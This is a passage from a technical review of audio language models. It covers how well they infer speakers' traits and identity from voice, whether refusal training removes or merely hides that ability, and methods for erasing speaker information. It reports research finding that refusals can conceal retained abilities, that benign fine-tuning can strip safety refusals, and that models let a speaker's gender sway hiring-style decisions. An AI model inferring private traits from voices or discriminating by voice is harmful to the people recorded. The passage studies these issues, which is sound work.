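|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.00 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| Kimi-Audio | 19.54 | 16.08 | 50.52 |
| Mimo-Audio | 24.40 | 30.99 | 5.80 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 45.27 | 44.60 | 1.41 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 24.74 | 51.70 | 18.45 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 42.29 | 45.77 | 26.93 |

Kimi-Audio scores well on social stratum and badly on income, and Qwen3-Omni does the reverse. This pattern would appear if each model tended to give the same answer regardless of the speaker, since it would score high where that answer is common and low where it is rare or fits no label. Random guessing among three equal groups would score about 33 per cent, so it can't explain a score of 1.41 per cent.

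A speaker's education could be audible, because people who have spent years lecturing may speak in a recognisable way. But a model might only be detecting that the recording is a lecture. In one example, the explanation given for the answer "Ph.D. or higher" is a "formal, academic setting". In another, the evidence given for a middle-class background is vocabulary and sentence structure, although the model was instructed to ignore the words.

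Wang, Lin and colleagues tried to rule out the wording as the source of the leak by giving models only the transcripts. Accuracy fell below chance, which they take to mean that the leak comes from the voice alone. This is poor evidence for that, because the models may have declined to guess from text, and every refusal counts as an error. The result also doesn't show that a model with the full recording ignores what the speaker is saying.

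Even classifiers trained for the purpose infer little about social position from a voice. Rahman and colleagues trained one to predict the professions of the celebrities in VoxCeleb2. It was right 53 per cent of the time from one recording and 60 per cent from all of a person's recordings, compared with 42 per cent for guessing at random in proportion to each profession's share of the data. That baseline implies that the largest profession makes up between 42 and 65 per cent of the data, so always guessing that profession might do as well as the classifier.

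*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) cites the HearSay results as showing that models recover sensitive information, including socioeconomic status and health, with high accuracy. However, gender is the only one of the eight traits that the models recover with high accuracy.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Wang, Lin and colleagues also had models describe the voice and connect its features to the trait before answering. They report that this raised Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy by 22.1 points on accent, 10.8 on income and 7.0 on education. But it lowered Kimi-Audio's accuracy on income by 13.7 points and Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on weight by 23.5.

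These changes don't fit the paper's main results. Kimi-Audio scores only 1.98 per cent on income and Qwen2.5-Omni 19.13 per cent on weight, so neither score could fall by that much. The changes fit if the main results already include the reasoning. Qwen3-Omni-Flash scores 28.35 per cent on accent in the main results. Subtracting 22.1 leaves 6.25, and 28.35 is 4.5 times that, which is the improvement the paper reports. On this reading, the model's income score without reasoning was only about 50 per cent, slightly below MERaLION's. The researchers may instead have used a different selection of clips for the comparison.

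The rerun by Wang, Liu and colleagues provides a separate check because it includes "thinking" versions of two models. For Qwen3-Omni, thinking raised accuracy on income from 44.60 to 49.35 per cent but lowered it on education from 45.27 to 36.20, and the overall score on the five traits hardly changed. Mimo-Audio's overall score rose from 26.43 to 34.53 per cent, mostly because of gains on income and social stratum. Thinking helped both models on the simpler questions about age and accent, by 3 to 6 points for Qwen3-Omni and by 13 to 18 for Mimo-Audio. Reasoning may therefore help models label the cues they detect in a voice, but it doesn't consistently help them infer more from it.

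### Are these two recordings of the same person?

Speaker verification is a stricter test than naming a trait, because two people can share a gender, an age and an accent. Thebaud, Wang and colleagues asked models to score from 0 to 100 their confidence that two VoxCeleb1 recordings came from the same speaker, then used the scores to compute equal error rates. In the hard list, the speakers in every pair share gender and nationality.

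| System | Original list (%) | Extended list (%) | Hard list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 22.62 | 21.88 | 38.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.15 | 37.09 | 47.55 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 37.01 | 34.83 | 45.43 |
| Kimi-Audio | 43.58 | 43.02 | 43.93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.13 | 45.64 | 44.26 |
| TinyLLaMA with added speaker vectors | 1.87 | 1.03 | 2.20 |
| ECAPA-TDNN alone | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.96 |

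A sixth model, AudioFlamingo3, gave no usable score for three quarters of the pairs. None of the models used more than 16 of the 101 possible scores, which makes their error rates somewhat imprecise.

GPT-4o-Audio's lead may come mostly from comparing broad traits. Imagine a system that accepts a pair whenever the two speakers share a gender and a nationality. It accepts every same-speaker pair and a share s of the different-speaker pairs, and its equal error rate is

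s/(1 + s)

if one interpolates between this rule and rejecting everything. Two speakers drawn at random from VoxCeleb1 share a gender about half the time and a nationality about 44 per cent of the time. If the two traits are independent, s is about 0.22 and the error rate is 18 per cent. GPT-4o-Audio does slightly worse than that on the extended list. On the hard list, where such a system would have an error rate of 50 per cent, GPT-4o-Audio manages 39, so it does seem to hear some differences beyond gender and nationality.

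The picture changes completely when a language model receives vectors made for the task. Thebaud, Wang and colleagues took TinyLLaMA, a small text model, and fed it the output of a frozen ECAPA-TDNN network through a single linear layer. They trained that layer and a small set of added weights in the language model, and scored each pair by

log [p(Yes) / p(No)]

the model's preference for one answer over the other. The error rate on the original list fell to 1.87 per cent. It was 5.48 per cent when they trained only the linear layer, so the language model also had to learn how to interpret the vectors. Training on just 600 speakers, with ten recordings each, was enough to reach 3.57 per cent. A larger model, Ministral3, got stuck at 14.76 per cent for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

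ECAPA-TDNN alone is still about twice as accurate. However, its results on the longer lists look a little too good, because the error rate on the hard list is usually about double that on the original list. Its training data may have included some of the speakers in those longer lists.

TinyLLaMA receives only ECAPA-TDNN's output, so its success doesn't show whether an ordinary assistant's own audio input is good enough. In *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closer to answering that. They joined two recordings with a second of silence and asked models how many speakers the result contained. Half of the pairs came from one person, so chance accuracy was 50 per cent. Kimi-Audio scored 70.2 per cent in a test where the different speakers shared a gender, but only 52.7 per cent when the recording devices varied. When Step-Audio 2 received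 the recordings separately, it scored 50.00 per cent in several tests, as a model would if it gave every pair the same answer.

Ren and colleagues then fine-tuned Kimi-Audio on up to nine million pairs, adjusting 18 million added parameters in a model of seven billion. Accuracy on same-gender pairs rose to about 95 per cent, compared with 99.3 for ECAPA-TDNN. On clips shorter than two seconds, the fine-tuned model was slightly more accurate, at 80.9 per cent against 78.8. The model's audio input probably already carried much of the necessary detail, since so small an adjustment could hardly have built a voice recogniser from nothing. Its original training had probably not required it to compare voices.

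Developers have begun to build models for this purpose. *SpeakerLLM* (2026) describes one that profiles speakers, compares two recordings and gives reasons for its verdict. The developers checked whether those reasons followed the format they had trained the model to use, but not whether they matched the computation that produced the verdict, so a convincing explanation may not reflect how the model reached it.

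General models also have trouble with finer descriptions of a single voice. In *SpeakerCard-1M*, Peng, Plchot and colleagues (2026) gave eight audio language models a recording and two written profiles that differed in one trait, then asked which profile matched. When the profiles differed in pitch level, the models chose correctly 49 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 88.66 per cent for a smaller system trained to match voices with text. Automatic tools supplied the pitch labels, and no human listener has confirmed them.

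### Who said what?

In 2024, audio language models had trouble even telling a man from a woman in a conversation. *Just ASR + LLM?* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2024) examined the English listening test from China's college entrance exam, on which such models seemed to do well. Of 919 questions about "the man" or "the woman", only 146 required the listener to know who was speaking. In the rest, the conversation offered only one plausible answer.

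The speech model WavLLM answered 58.2 per cent of the 146 identity-critical questions correctly, and Qwen-Audio answered 43.2 per cent. Llama 3 scored 64.3 per cent from a transcript alone, probably helped by hints such as names and titles. It scored 91.8 per cent when the transcript also marked each speaker's gender. A text-only version of WavLLM scored 50.0 per cent, but with so few questions, the eight-point gap between the two versions could be due to chance.

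Wu and colleagues tested models on 1,000 synthetic dialogues, with the hints removed, in which a man and a woman each name a favourite food, drink or city. Every model performed at chance when asked for the woman's favourite with the man's also among the options. When the correct answer was "none of the above", WavLLM almost always chose the other speaker's favourite.

Newer models can clearly tell a man's voice from a woman's, at least when a clip has one speaker. They still have difficulty connecting a speaker's voice to what that speaker said earlier. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this with recordings of 18 people, in which someone confides a secret and then either the same person or an impostor asks for it. Gemini-3-Pro decided correctly whether to reveal the secret 77.2 per cent of the time in English and 70.3 per cent in Chinese, while most open models scored close to the 50 per cent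 expected from guessing. Qwen3-Omni withheld the secret from only 8.3 per cent of impostors in English. The test requires a model both to detect the change of voice and to infer that it should withhold the secret, so a low score could reflect a failure at either.

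## Does refusal training remove the ability or only hide it?

Refusal training, which teaches a model after its main training to decline certain requests, appears to stop a voice assistant from stating a speaker's traits while leaving most of its ability to detect them in place. If the training had removed the ability, nobody could recover those traits from the model's vectors. The evidence that the ability is only hidden is fairly good for gender and weaker for other traits. Most of it concerns OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, and is indirect because outsiders can't examine that model's vectors.

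### What OpenAI trained GPT-4o to do

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says GPT-4o should refuse to identify a person from the sound of their voice. The model may name a speaker if the words spoken identify them, and it should still recognise famous quotations. If a stranger reads out "four score and seven years ago", it should attribute the quotation to Abraham Lincoln, but if a celebrity says something ordinary, it should decline to name the celebrity.

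GPT-4o should also refuse to make what OpenAI calls ungrounded inferences, judgements that audio alone could not settle. These include inferences about race, occupation, socioeconomic status, religion, intelligence, appearance and gender identity. For traits that audio could plausibly reveal, such as accent and nationality, the model should hedge its answer, for example by saying that the speaker sounds as if they have a British accent.

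OpenAI scored an early version and the released version on how often they followed these rules.

| Behaviour | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a voice when it should | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Complies with an identification request when it should | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Refuses or hedges correctly on traits | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Failures to refuse fell from 17 per cent to 2 per cent. The released model still mishandled 17 per cent of the identification requests it should have answered, such as those about famous quotations. The early version already refused most requests to identify a voice, so it isn't a baseline without refusal training. The last row combines refusals with hedged answers, so we can't tell from it which of the two improved.

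All three rows measure behaviour, so a refusal counts as correct whether or not the model recognised the voice. For some questions, the model may have little ability to hide. No one has good evidence that a model can judge a speaker's intelligence from their voice, so refusing that question mainly prevents a baseless guess. Whether training hides or removes an ability matters more for identity, gender and accent, which a voice carries information about.

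### Why refusing doesn't require forgetting

In its simplest form, refusal training gives the model a recording a and a question q, and minimises

L = −log p(refusal | a, q)

In refusal training, the correct reply is the same for every voice, so the model can learn to produce it from the question alone, without discarding any information about the speaker.

In a simple model, refusal training needs to change only one score. Suppose the model chooses between "female", "male" and a refusal by applying the softmax function to their scores, g, −g and z. For one woman's recording, g is 3. If z is −3, the model answers "female" 99.5 per cent of the time. If training raises z to 8 whenever a question concerns the speaker, the model refuses 99.3 per cent of the time, but "female" is still about 400 times as probable as "male".

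Training also puts slight pressure on g, because making "female" less likely makes a refusal more likely. That pressure almost disappears once the model refuses nearly every time. A model could therefore reach a very low loss and keep its judgement of the voice intact.

How much refusal training can change also depends on which parts of the model it updates. If developers freeze the speech encoder, any removal would have to happen later, in the projector or the language model. GPT-4o processes all its inputs and outputs with one network, so OpenAI's training could in principle have altered how it represents voices. But OpenAI also wanted it to describe accents, which requires representing them.

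### How to tell hiding from removal

The most direct test is to probe a model for a speaker trait before and after refusal training. If training only hides the information, probes should predict the trait about equally well from both versions. If training removes it, accuracy should fall to chance at every layer that could affect the answer, even with nonlinear probes. The second version needs newly trained probes, because the information could remain in a direction the old ones don't use.

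Testing only the last layer would be misleading, because speaker identity fades from the audio positions of Gemma-4-12B's last layer even without refusal training. *Beyond Decodability* made this kind of before-and-after comparison for transcription training. Doing the same for refusal training requires the model's weights from before and after that training, which outsiders don't have for GPT-4o.

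Another approach is to check the accuracy of the answers a model gives when it doesn't refuse. If it is much better than chance, the ability is still there. Poor accuracy is harder to interpret, because the model may answer questions about only certain recordings or give vague replies when it could be more specific.

A trait can also affect decisions that don't mention it. To test this, an experimenter can have different voices read the same words and ask the model for a decision that shouldn't depend on the voice. If the decisions consistently differ between men and women, the model must still be using something that distinguishes their voices. If they don't, the information may be absent, or the model may not use it for that decision.

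The last test is how quickly the ability returns with retraining. Suppose a refusing model needs 50 labelled recordings to state gender accurately again, while a similar model that never had the ability needs 5,000. The first model must then have kept most of what the task requires. Without the second model, fast learning is weak evidence, because gender is easy to learn from almost any speech vectors. In Jo and colleagues' related work on the readout, retraining only the scores for the answer letters recovered many of the missing answers.

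Refusals can also disappear without anyone trying to undo them. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that after further training on harmless audio, models could still recognise harmful requests but stopped refusing them.

### What a low score can and can't show

On the HearSay benchmark, GPT-4o-Audio refused 63.44 per cent of the questions about gender and answered 4.26 per cent correctly. The remaining 32.30 per cent of its replies were neither refusals nor correct answers. The accuracy calculation counts every refusal as an error, so the low score is not enough to show that the model is almost entirely unable to identify gender.

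The score depends on three quantities:

C = (1 − R − U) × A

Here C is the share of all questions answered correctly, R is the share refused, U is the share of replies that give no usable answer, and A is the accuracy of the real answers. The benchmark reports C and R but not U and A. GPT-4o would get its score of 4.26 per cent if it gave real answers to 8.5 per cent of the questions and guessed at random, or if it gave real answers to 4.6 per cent and was right 93 per cent of the time, like the average open model.

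In either case, about 28 to 32 per cent of the replies were neither refusals nor real answers. They might have been vague descriptions or comments on the content. If every reply except the refusals had instead named a gender, only 12 per cent of those answers would be right, far worse than guessing. Reversing each answer would give 88 per cent accuracy, so even that model would have to distinguish men from women well.

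When Thebaud, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-Audio to compare two voices, it almost always named the speaker's gender, which is more direct evidence of the ability.

The next table gives the model's results on all eight HearSay traits. The last two columns are calculated from the refusal and accuracy rates that Wang, Lin and colleagues report.

| Trait | Refused (%) | Correct (%) | Neither (%) | Correct among replies that weren't refusals (%) |
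|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.44 | 4.26 | 32.30 | 11.7 |
| Age | 25.87 | 2.62 | 71.51 | 3.5 |
| Accent | 54.35 | 6.49 | 39.16 | 14.2 |
| Education | 65.00 | 20.66 | 14.34 | 59.0 |
| Income | 94.17 | 0.05 | 5.78 | 0.9 |
| Social stratum | 49.26 | 15.29 | 35.45 | 30.1 |
| Weight | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No replies |
| Health | 20.16 | 34.74 | 45.10 | 43.5 |

These refusals follow OpenAI's rules only loosely. Income and social stratum both concern socioeconomic status, yet the model refused almost every question about one and only half of those about the other. It also refused more than half of the accent questions, which it should have answered with a hedge. HearSay's forensic-profiler prompt may cause refusals that a casual question about an accent would not.

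The low scores for accent and age don't match the results on simpler questions either. When Wang, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-Audio whether an accent was native or non-native, it was right 80.5 per cent of the time. It placed speakers in the correct one of three age groups 58.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. These results show that the model can detect accent and age to some extent, but not how well it could do on HearSay itself.

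The apparent hidden ability to recognise speakers' education didn't hold up in the retest by Wang, Liu and colleagues. In the earlier test, 59 per cent of the replies that weren't refusals were correct, while guessing among four equal groups would give 25 per cent.

| Trait | Refused in the retest (%) | Correct among answered questions (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 21.00 | 20.00 | 25.00 |
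| Income | 98.00 | 50.00 | 33.33 |
| Social stratum | 16.80 | 36.78 | 33.33 |
| Weight | 91.88 | 21.43 | 25.00 |
| Health | 10.60 | 44.74 | 50.00 |

When GPT-4o-Audio refused less often, its accuracy on education was below chance. Its accuracy on income was 50 per cent, but this appears to come from five correct answers out of ten. There is little sign that refusals were hiding a real ability on these five traits.

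The refusal rate also fell between the two tests, from 65 to 21 per cent for education and from 49 to 17 per cent for social stratum, with no known change to the model. The second test used a different judge and added a reminder that the speaker's voice might matter. Either difference could have affected the result, as could the choice of clips, so a refusal rate describes a model under particular test conditions.

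### Uneven refusals in other models

Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 61.12 per cent of HearSay's questions about income and 43.77 per cent of those about weight, but only 1.55 per cent of those about gender. It identified gender correctly in 94.12 per cent of all clips. When it did answer about income, it was right only 17 per cent of the time, so it refused most often about the trait it was least able to identify. Refusing in this way makes some sense for avoiding baseless claims, but it does little to keep a speaker's traits private.

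Refusals make Gemini 2.5 Pro's income score difficult to interpret. The model was right on 34.58 per cent of all clips, about what guessing among three equal groups would give. But it refused 46.33 per cent of the questions, and 64 per cent of its other replies were correct. The 64 per cent could reflect a real ability, a tendency to give one answer that happened to be common, or a tendency to answer only the easier clips.

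The next generation of Gemini refused far less often. In the retest by Wang, Liu and colleagues, Gemini-3-Flash refused 0.20 per cent of income questions and Gemini-3-Pro 3.00 per cent. GPT-4o-Audio refused nearly all income questions in both tests, so the change of conditions probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Across the five traits, the two Gemini-3 models refused 2.5 and 4.3 per cent of questions, compared with 44.7 per cent for GPT-4o-Audio. OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4o-Audio, the model that refused most often, before Wang, Liu and colleagues ran their follow-up experiments.

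### Refusals from an instruction alone

Wang, Lin and colleagues also tested an instruction not to infer personal attributes. They compared six models' refusal rates with and without it, and the table shows the averages.

| Trait | Refused without the instruction (%) | Refused with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 27.76 | 99.93 |
| Education | 5.15 | 57.96 |
| Social stratum | 7.19 | 55.17 |
| Weight | 17.09 | 54.35 |
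| Health | 15.03 | 43.73 |
| Age | 1.17 | 31.56 |
| Accent | 0.13 | 14.48 |
| Gender | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The 54.35 per cent refusal rate for weight is the average of the six listed results. The paper gives the average as 37.68 per cent, which matches counting MiniCPM-o-2.6's refusal rate as zero instead of the listed 100 per cent.

An instruction doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't remove an ability. Qwen3-Omni-Flash had scored higher than any other model on income, but with the instruction it refused every question about it. Whatever its original score measured, the model could give the same answers again if someone deleted the instruction. Refusal training does change the weights, so it could remove an ability, but a high refusal rate isn't evidence that it has.

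The instruction had almost no effect on gender, the trait that models identify best. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that physiological traits resist this kind of defence. That doesn't fit their results very well, because refusals rose sharply for weight and health, which they also class as physiological. Models may instead not treat gender as private, since people often mention it in ordinary descriptions. For age, the effect depended on the model. Kimi-Audio's refusal rate rose from almost zero to 97.96 per cent, while Qwen3-Omni-Flash's fell from 1.12 to 0.45 per cent.

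### Does the voice still affect decisions?

*The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o more directly and found that it was inconsistent in refusing to identify speakers or state their traits. When it did answer, it was often correct. Refusal training therefore can't have removed the ability completely, at least for identity and gender.

They also tested whether a speaker's voice affects GPT-4o's decisions when it isn't asked to describe the speaker. They used 43 synthetic voices from Google, 20 male and 23 female, all saying "I consider myself a great construction worker", and asked GPT-4o whether each speaker should be promoted. It recommended promotion for 13 of the male voices (65 per cent) and 8 of the female voices (34.8 per cent).

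The words were identical, so a cascade that transcribed every voice correctly would have given its language model the same transcript each time. In GPT-4o, something in the audio must have affected the recommendation. He and colleagues set the model to always choose its most probable reply, which should rule out most random variation, although commercial models can still vary slightly between identical requests. Running the same recording several times would show whether GPT-4o's replies varied in this way.

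The evidence that gender was the cause is weaker. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time if gender had no effect. A 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about zero to more than 50 points. Synthetic voices also differ in accent, speed and recording quality, and with so few voices, the male and female groups could easily differ in these too.

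Other versions of the experiment gave mixed results:

- **Make-up sales.** When the voices claimed to be great make-up salespeople, GPT-4o recommended promotion for 9 of the 20 men (45 per cent) and 6 of the 23 women (26 per cent). A gap of that size would arise by chance about 22 per cent of the time.
- **Career advice.** GPT-4o recommended carpentry over housekeeping to 75 per cent of the men and 70 per cent of the women, a negligible difference with so few voices.
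- **Confidence.** Asked whether the speaker sounded confident, GPT-4o said yes for all 43 voices, so the result can't reveal a difference between the groups.

The make-up result goes in the same direction as the first, but the two experiments use the same voices, so they aren't independent. If a few of the male voices happened to sound more polished, both results would lean towards men. A job stereotype would also be expected to favour women in make-up sales, but the model favoured men.

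Wang, Liu and colleagues ran a larger test with pairs of voices. A man and a woman read the same description of their qualifications, and the model chose who suited a job better. Each pair appeared twice, with the order reversed the second time. The bias score is

B = 100 × (S − K) / (S + K + F)

where S counts choices that match the gender stereotype of the job, K counts choices that go against it, and F counts neutral answers.

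| Model | Jobs associated with women (English / Chinese) | Jobs associated with men (English / Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | +1.0 / +7.6 | +3.4 / −4.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | +44.8 / +51.3 | +38.7 / +49.6 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | +52.4 / +52.4 | +11.1 / +11.3 |

None of GPT-4o-Audio's four scores differs significantly from zero, while all of the Gemini scores do. This doesn't make GPT-4o-Audio's decisions fair, because a model that always chose the first voice would also score zero, since reversing the order cancels out that preference. GPT-4o-Audio gave a neutral answer to only 9.0 per cent of the English occupation questions and 19.7 per cent of the Chinese ones, even though the candidates were equally qualified.

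The Gemini results show that a speaker's gender can influence a decision without appearing in the question or the transcript. They aren't evidence about refusal training, because these models rarely refuse questions about speakers. The test may exaggerate the bias, since the model must choose between candidates and has no neutral option. Across the seven other models and variants, adding a neutral option lowered the average bias score, which covers several traits, from 14.5 to 8.9.

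OpenAI included a diverse set of voices in GPT-4o's training so that it would treat them alike. In OpenAI's tests with 27 voices, the model did slightly but not significantly worse on knowledge and common-sense questions than with OpenAI's standard voices, and its refusals didn't vary by voice. Those tests have right answers that don't depend on the speaker, whereas a promotion decision based on one sentence has none, so a small influence from the voice can change it. That may be why He and colleagues found variation where OpenAI found almost none.

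### A comparison with text models

The same question arises in research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose particular knowledge. He et al. cite studies of text models to support their view that safety training and unlearning often leave the underlying information in place. These studies make it more plausible that refusal training only hides the ability in speech models too, but the comparison between text and speech models has limits.

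Unlearning in a text model tries to erase a fact stored in the weights. Information about a speaker's gender is instead in each new recording, and the weights only determine how the model represents it. Erasing the ability to recognise gender would therefore mean changing how the model processes all voices, including how it processes the pitch and resonances that help it tell sounds apart.

To name a speaker, a model needs a representation of the voice and a stored link between that voice and a name. Unlearning could in principle erase the link and leave the representation intact. The model could then no longer name the speaker, but it could still tell whether two recordings came from them, if it could do so before. The model may have no stored link for a private individual, but anyone could supply the link by giving it a labelled recording.

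### When hiding may be enough

If the harm lies in disclosure, a reliable refusal prevents it, whatever information the model's vectors contain. Someone who plays a stranger's voice to an assistant and asks who is speaking won't learn the name if the assistant refuses. He et al. acknowledge the argument that training a model to refuse is simpler than restricting the audio information it receives, but they prefer to give it only what its task requires.

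Removal would also take away useful abilities. A language tutor has to detect an accent to correct pronunciation, and an assistant has to recognise that a speaker is a child to respond appropriately. GPT-4o-Audio made little use of such cues in tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues. It could tell slurred from sober speech 92.8 per cent of the time, but when a slurred voice asked for something like driving directions, it took the speaker's state into account in only 2.7 per cent of its replies. Better training could correct that, but only if the model can still detect slurred speech.

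If refusal training only hides the ability to identify a voice, it protects people only when the model refuses. OpenAI's figure of 0.98 implies 20,000 failures to refuse per million requests to identify a voice, if real requests resemble those in its test. Some of those failures would be wrong guesses, which can also cause harm.

Refusals do very little to prevent harms that don't involve disclosure. If an employer screens applicants with a voice model that favours men, other applicants lose out even if the model never mentions gender. Refusals may make such bias harder to discover, because an auditor can't ask the model what it has inferred about a speaker. The auditor has to compare decisions across many voices, as He and colleagues did, and needs far more than 43 to detect a modest difference.

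The distinction may also matter legally. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get informed written consent before collecting a voiceprint. He et al. consider it unsettled whether an audio language model's internal representations would count as voiceprints, or whether an ability to identify people proves that the model has stored any. If a court ruled that the representations do count, a model that had learned someone's voice without consent would still contain their voiceprint, even if it always refused to name them.

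## Can speaker information be removed, and at what cost?

Researchers can remove much of the speaker information from an encoder's vectors with little damage to the information about words. They can't yet remove all of it, especially for speakers whose voices they didn't use to develop the method. Disguising the voice in the recording can also leave some traits detectable. A cascade hides the most speaker information from the language model because it passes on only a transcript, but it also discards tone and pronunciation.

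### Separate directions for voices and sounds

Speaker information would be easy to remove if speakers differed only along certain directions in a model's representation space, and speech sounds differed only along directions orthogonal to those. Orthogonal directions meet at a right angle, so moving along one doesn't change the position along the other. Deleting the speaker directions would therefore leave the information about speech sounds intact.

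Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, looked for such directions in models including CPC (contrastive predictive coding), an older type that learns to tell the true upcoming frame from wrong ones. They averaged the vectors for each of 40 audiobook readers and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages vary most. They then did the same for 39 speech sounds. In the larger CPC model, the absolute cosine between each of the 20 main speaker directions and its closest sound direction averaged only 0.13, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means parallel.

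Chance alone would produce a cosine almost that low, since a random direction in 512 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.11 with the closest of 39 orthogonal directions. Training still matters. Mohamed and colleagues found that in an untrained copy of the network, the two main speaker directions were strongly aligned with the two main sound directions.

Mohamed and colleagues also wanted a single score that gives more weight to directions with more variance. They delete the speaker directions one at a time, strongest first, and measure how much of the variance between the sounds' averages remains. Their score, cumulative residual variance, is

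CRV = ∫₀¹ r(x) dx

where x is the share of the variance between speakers deleted so far and r(x) is the share of the variance between sounds that remains. A score of 1 means that the two are fully orthogonal. Suppose one direction accounts for 80 per cent of the variance between speakers and another for 20 per cent. If the sounds have a tenth of their variance along the stronger direction and none along the weaker one, the score is 0.90. If the overlap is with the weaker direction instead, the score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98.

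All six trained models scored high. Untrained HuBERT also scored fairly high in its last layers, so training doesn't explain all of the separation. Within each model, higher-scoring layers tended to be better for recognising speech sounds.

*Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2026) examined what individual directions in WavLM Large's features represent. The study averaged the model's layer-6 vectors over each recording and found the 50 directions along which these averages varied most. The first direction correlated with pitch and gender, the second with loudness and speaking rate, and the fourth with the second-lowest resonance of the vocal tract.

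Janse van Rensburg and colleagues then shifted the recordings' vectors along one direction at a time and turned them back into sound. Moving along the first direction changed the average pitch from about 100 to 300 hertz but the loudness by only about 5 decibels. Moving along the second changed the loudness from about 40 to 70 decibels. The lowest resonance and the stability of the pitch did not change systematically when the vectors moved along the directions that correlated with them. The correlations come from 100 recordings of only ten people, so some of the weaker ones may be coincidences. The researchers leave open whether such shifts would hide who is speaking.

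### Deleting the speaker directions

Once someone has found the speaker directions, deleting them takes one line of algebra. Write the directions as the columns of a matrix U, each of length 1 and orthogonal to the others, and replace every vector h with

h′ = h − UUᵀh

The product Uᵀh measures how far h extends along each speaker direction. Multiplying by U turns those measurements back into a vector, which the formula subtracts.

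For example, suppose that vectors have two numbers and the only speaker direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). One person's vowel has the vector (4, 3). Its component along u is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, so the method subtracts 4.8u, or (2.88, 3.84), and leaves (1.12, −0.84). Another person's version of the same vowel has the vector (1, −1), whose component along u is −0.2. Subtracting −0.2u also leaves (1.12, −0.84), so the two voices now have the same vector.

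Deleting a speaker direction can also shrink the differences between sounds, by an amount that depends on the angle between that direction and each difference. If two vowels differ by (1, 0), that difference has a cosine of 0.6 with the speaker direction u, and deleting u shrinks its length from 1 to 0.8. With a cosine of 0.13, it would shrink by less than 1 per cent.

Liu and colleagues tried this on the larger CPC model in two ways. They first deleted 40 directions calculated from the 40 people they tested, and then tried 57 directions calculated from 251 other people instead. The last row of the table gives the results of an ABX test, which measures whether the model can tell similar sequences of sounds apart when different people say them.

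| Error rate (%) | Original vectors | Directions from the same speakers | Directions from other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the speaker | 0.45 | 82.30 | 65.52 |
| Identifying the speech sound | 25.18 | 25.37 | Not given |
| ABX across speakers | 4.11 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

Deleting the speaker directions had almost no effect on how accurately speech sounds were recognised, and it made sounds from different people slightly easier to compare. The probe still identified new speakers correctly in 34 per cent of frames, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the method removes nearly all the speaker information is too strong for new speakers. A simpler method, subtracting each recording's average vector, removed slightly more speaker information (the probe's error rate was 69.04 per cent) but helped less with comparing sounds.

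*Eta-WavLM* (2025) uses a linear equation to remove speaker identity from WavLM representations. It reports that speaker classification becomes much less accurate and that recordings no longer cluster by speaker on a two-dimensional plot. Such a plot can't rule out remaining speaker information.

### Erasing a trait from every linear probe

Deleting the directions that one probe uses may leave others from which a new probe can predict the same trait. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average vector. Erasing gender in this sense requires making the average vectors for men and women equal.

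LEACE does so with the smallest possible change to the vectors:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix W rescales the vectors so they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the trait, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a trait with two classes, this deletes one dimension.

The guarantee holds only for the data used to calculate the averages. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) tested the eraser on new speakers. They calculated it from 40 people's speech, applied it to layer 11 of HuBERT Base, and trained and tested a speaker probe on single frames from 40 other people. The probe's accuracy fell from 79.9 to 54.4 per cent. Always naming the most common speaker would score 2.7 per cent. When they calculated the eraser from the same data they used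 to train the probe, accuracy fell to that baseline. An experiment that reuses speakers can make removal look complete when it would fail on new speakers.

They then calculated the eraser from 1,172 people and deleted more dimensions.

| Dimensions deleted (of 768) | Speaker accuracy (%) | Speech sound error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.9 | 12.2 |
| 40 | 39.7 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 23.8 | 12.6 |
| 300 | 11.3 | 14.0 |
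| 500 | 6.9 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 3.7 | 36.6 |

Deleting 100 dimensions removes most of the speaker information that a linear probe can use, with almost no increase in errors on speech sounds. Removing the rest adds progressively more errors. With 500 dimensions deleted, errors on speech sounds have risen by 40 per cent, and the speaker probe is still right two and a half times as often as the baseline. These figures are for single frames, so a probe on whole recordings would probably identify speakers more accurately.

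Speaker identity is harder to erase than gender because there are always new speakers. The average representations of men and women are enough to find the direction that separates the two groups, but a method fitted to a thousand speakers can miss ways in which new speakers differ from each other.

### Why a nonlinear probe may still succeed

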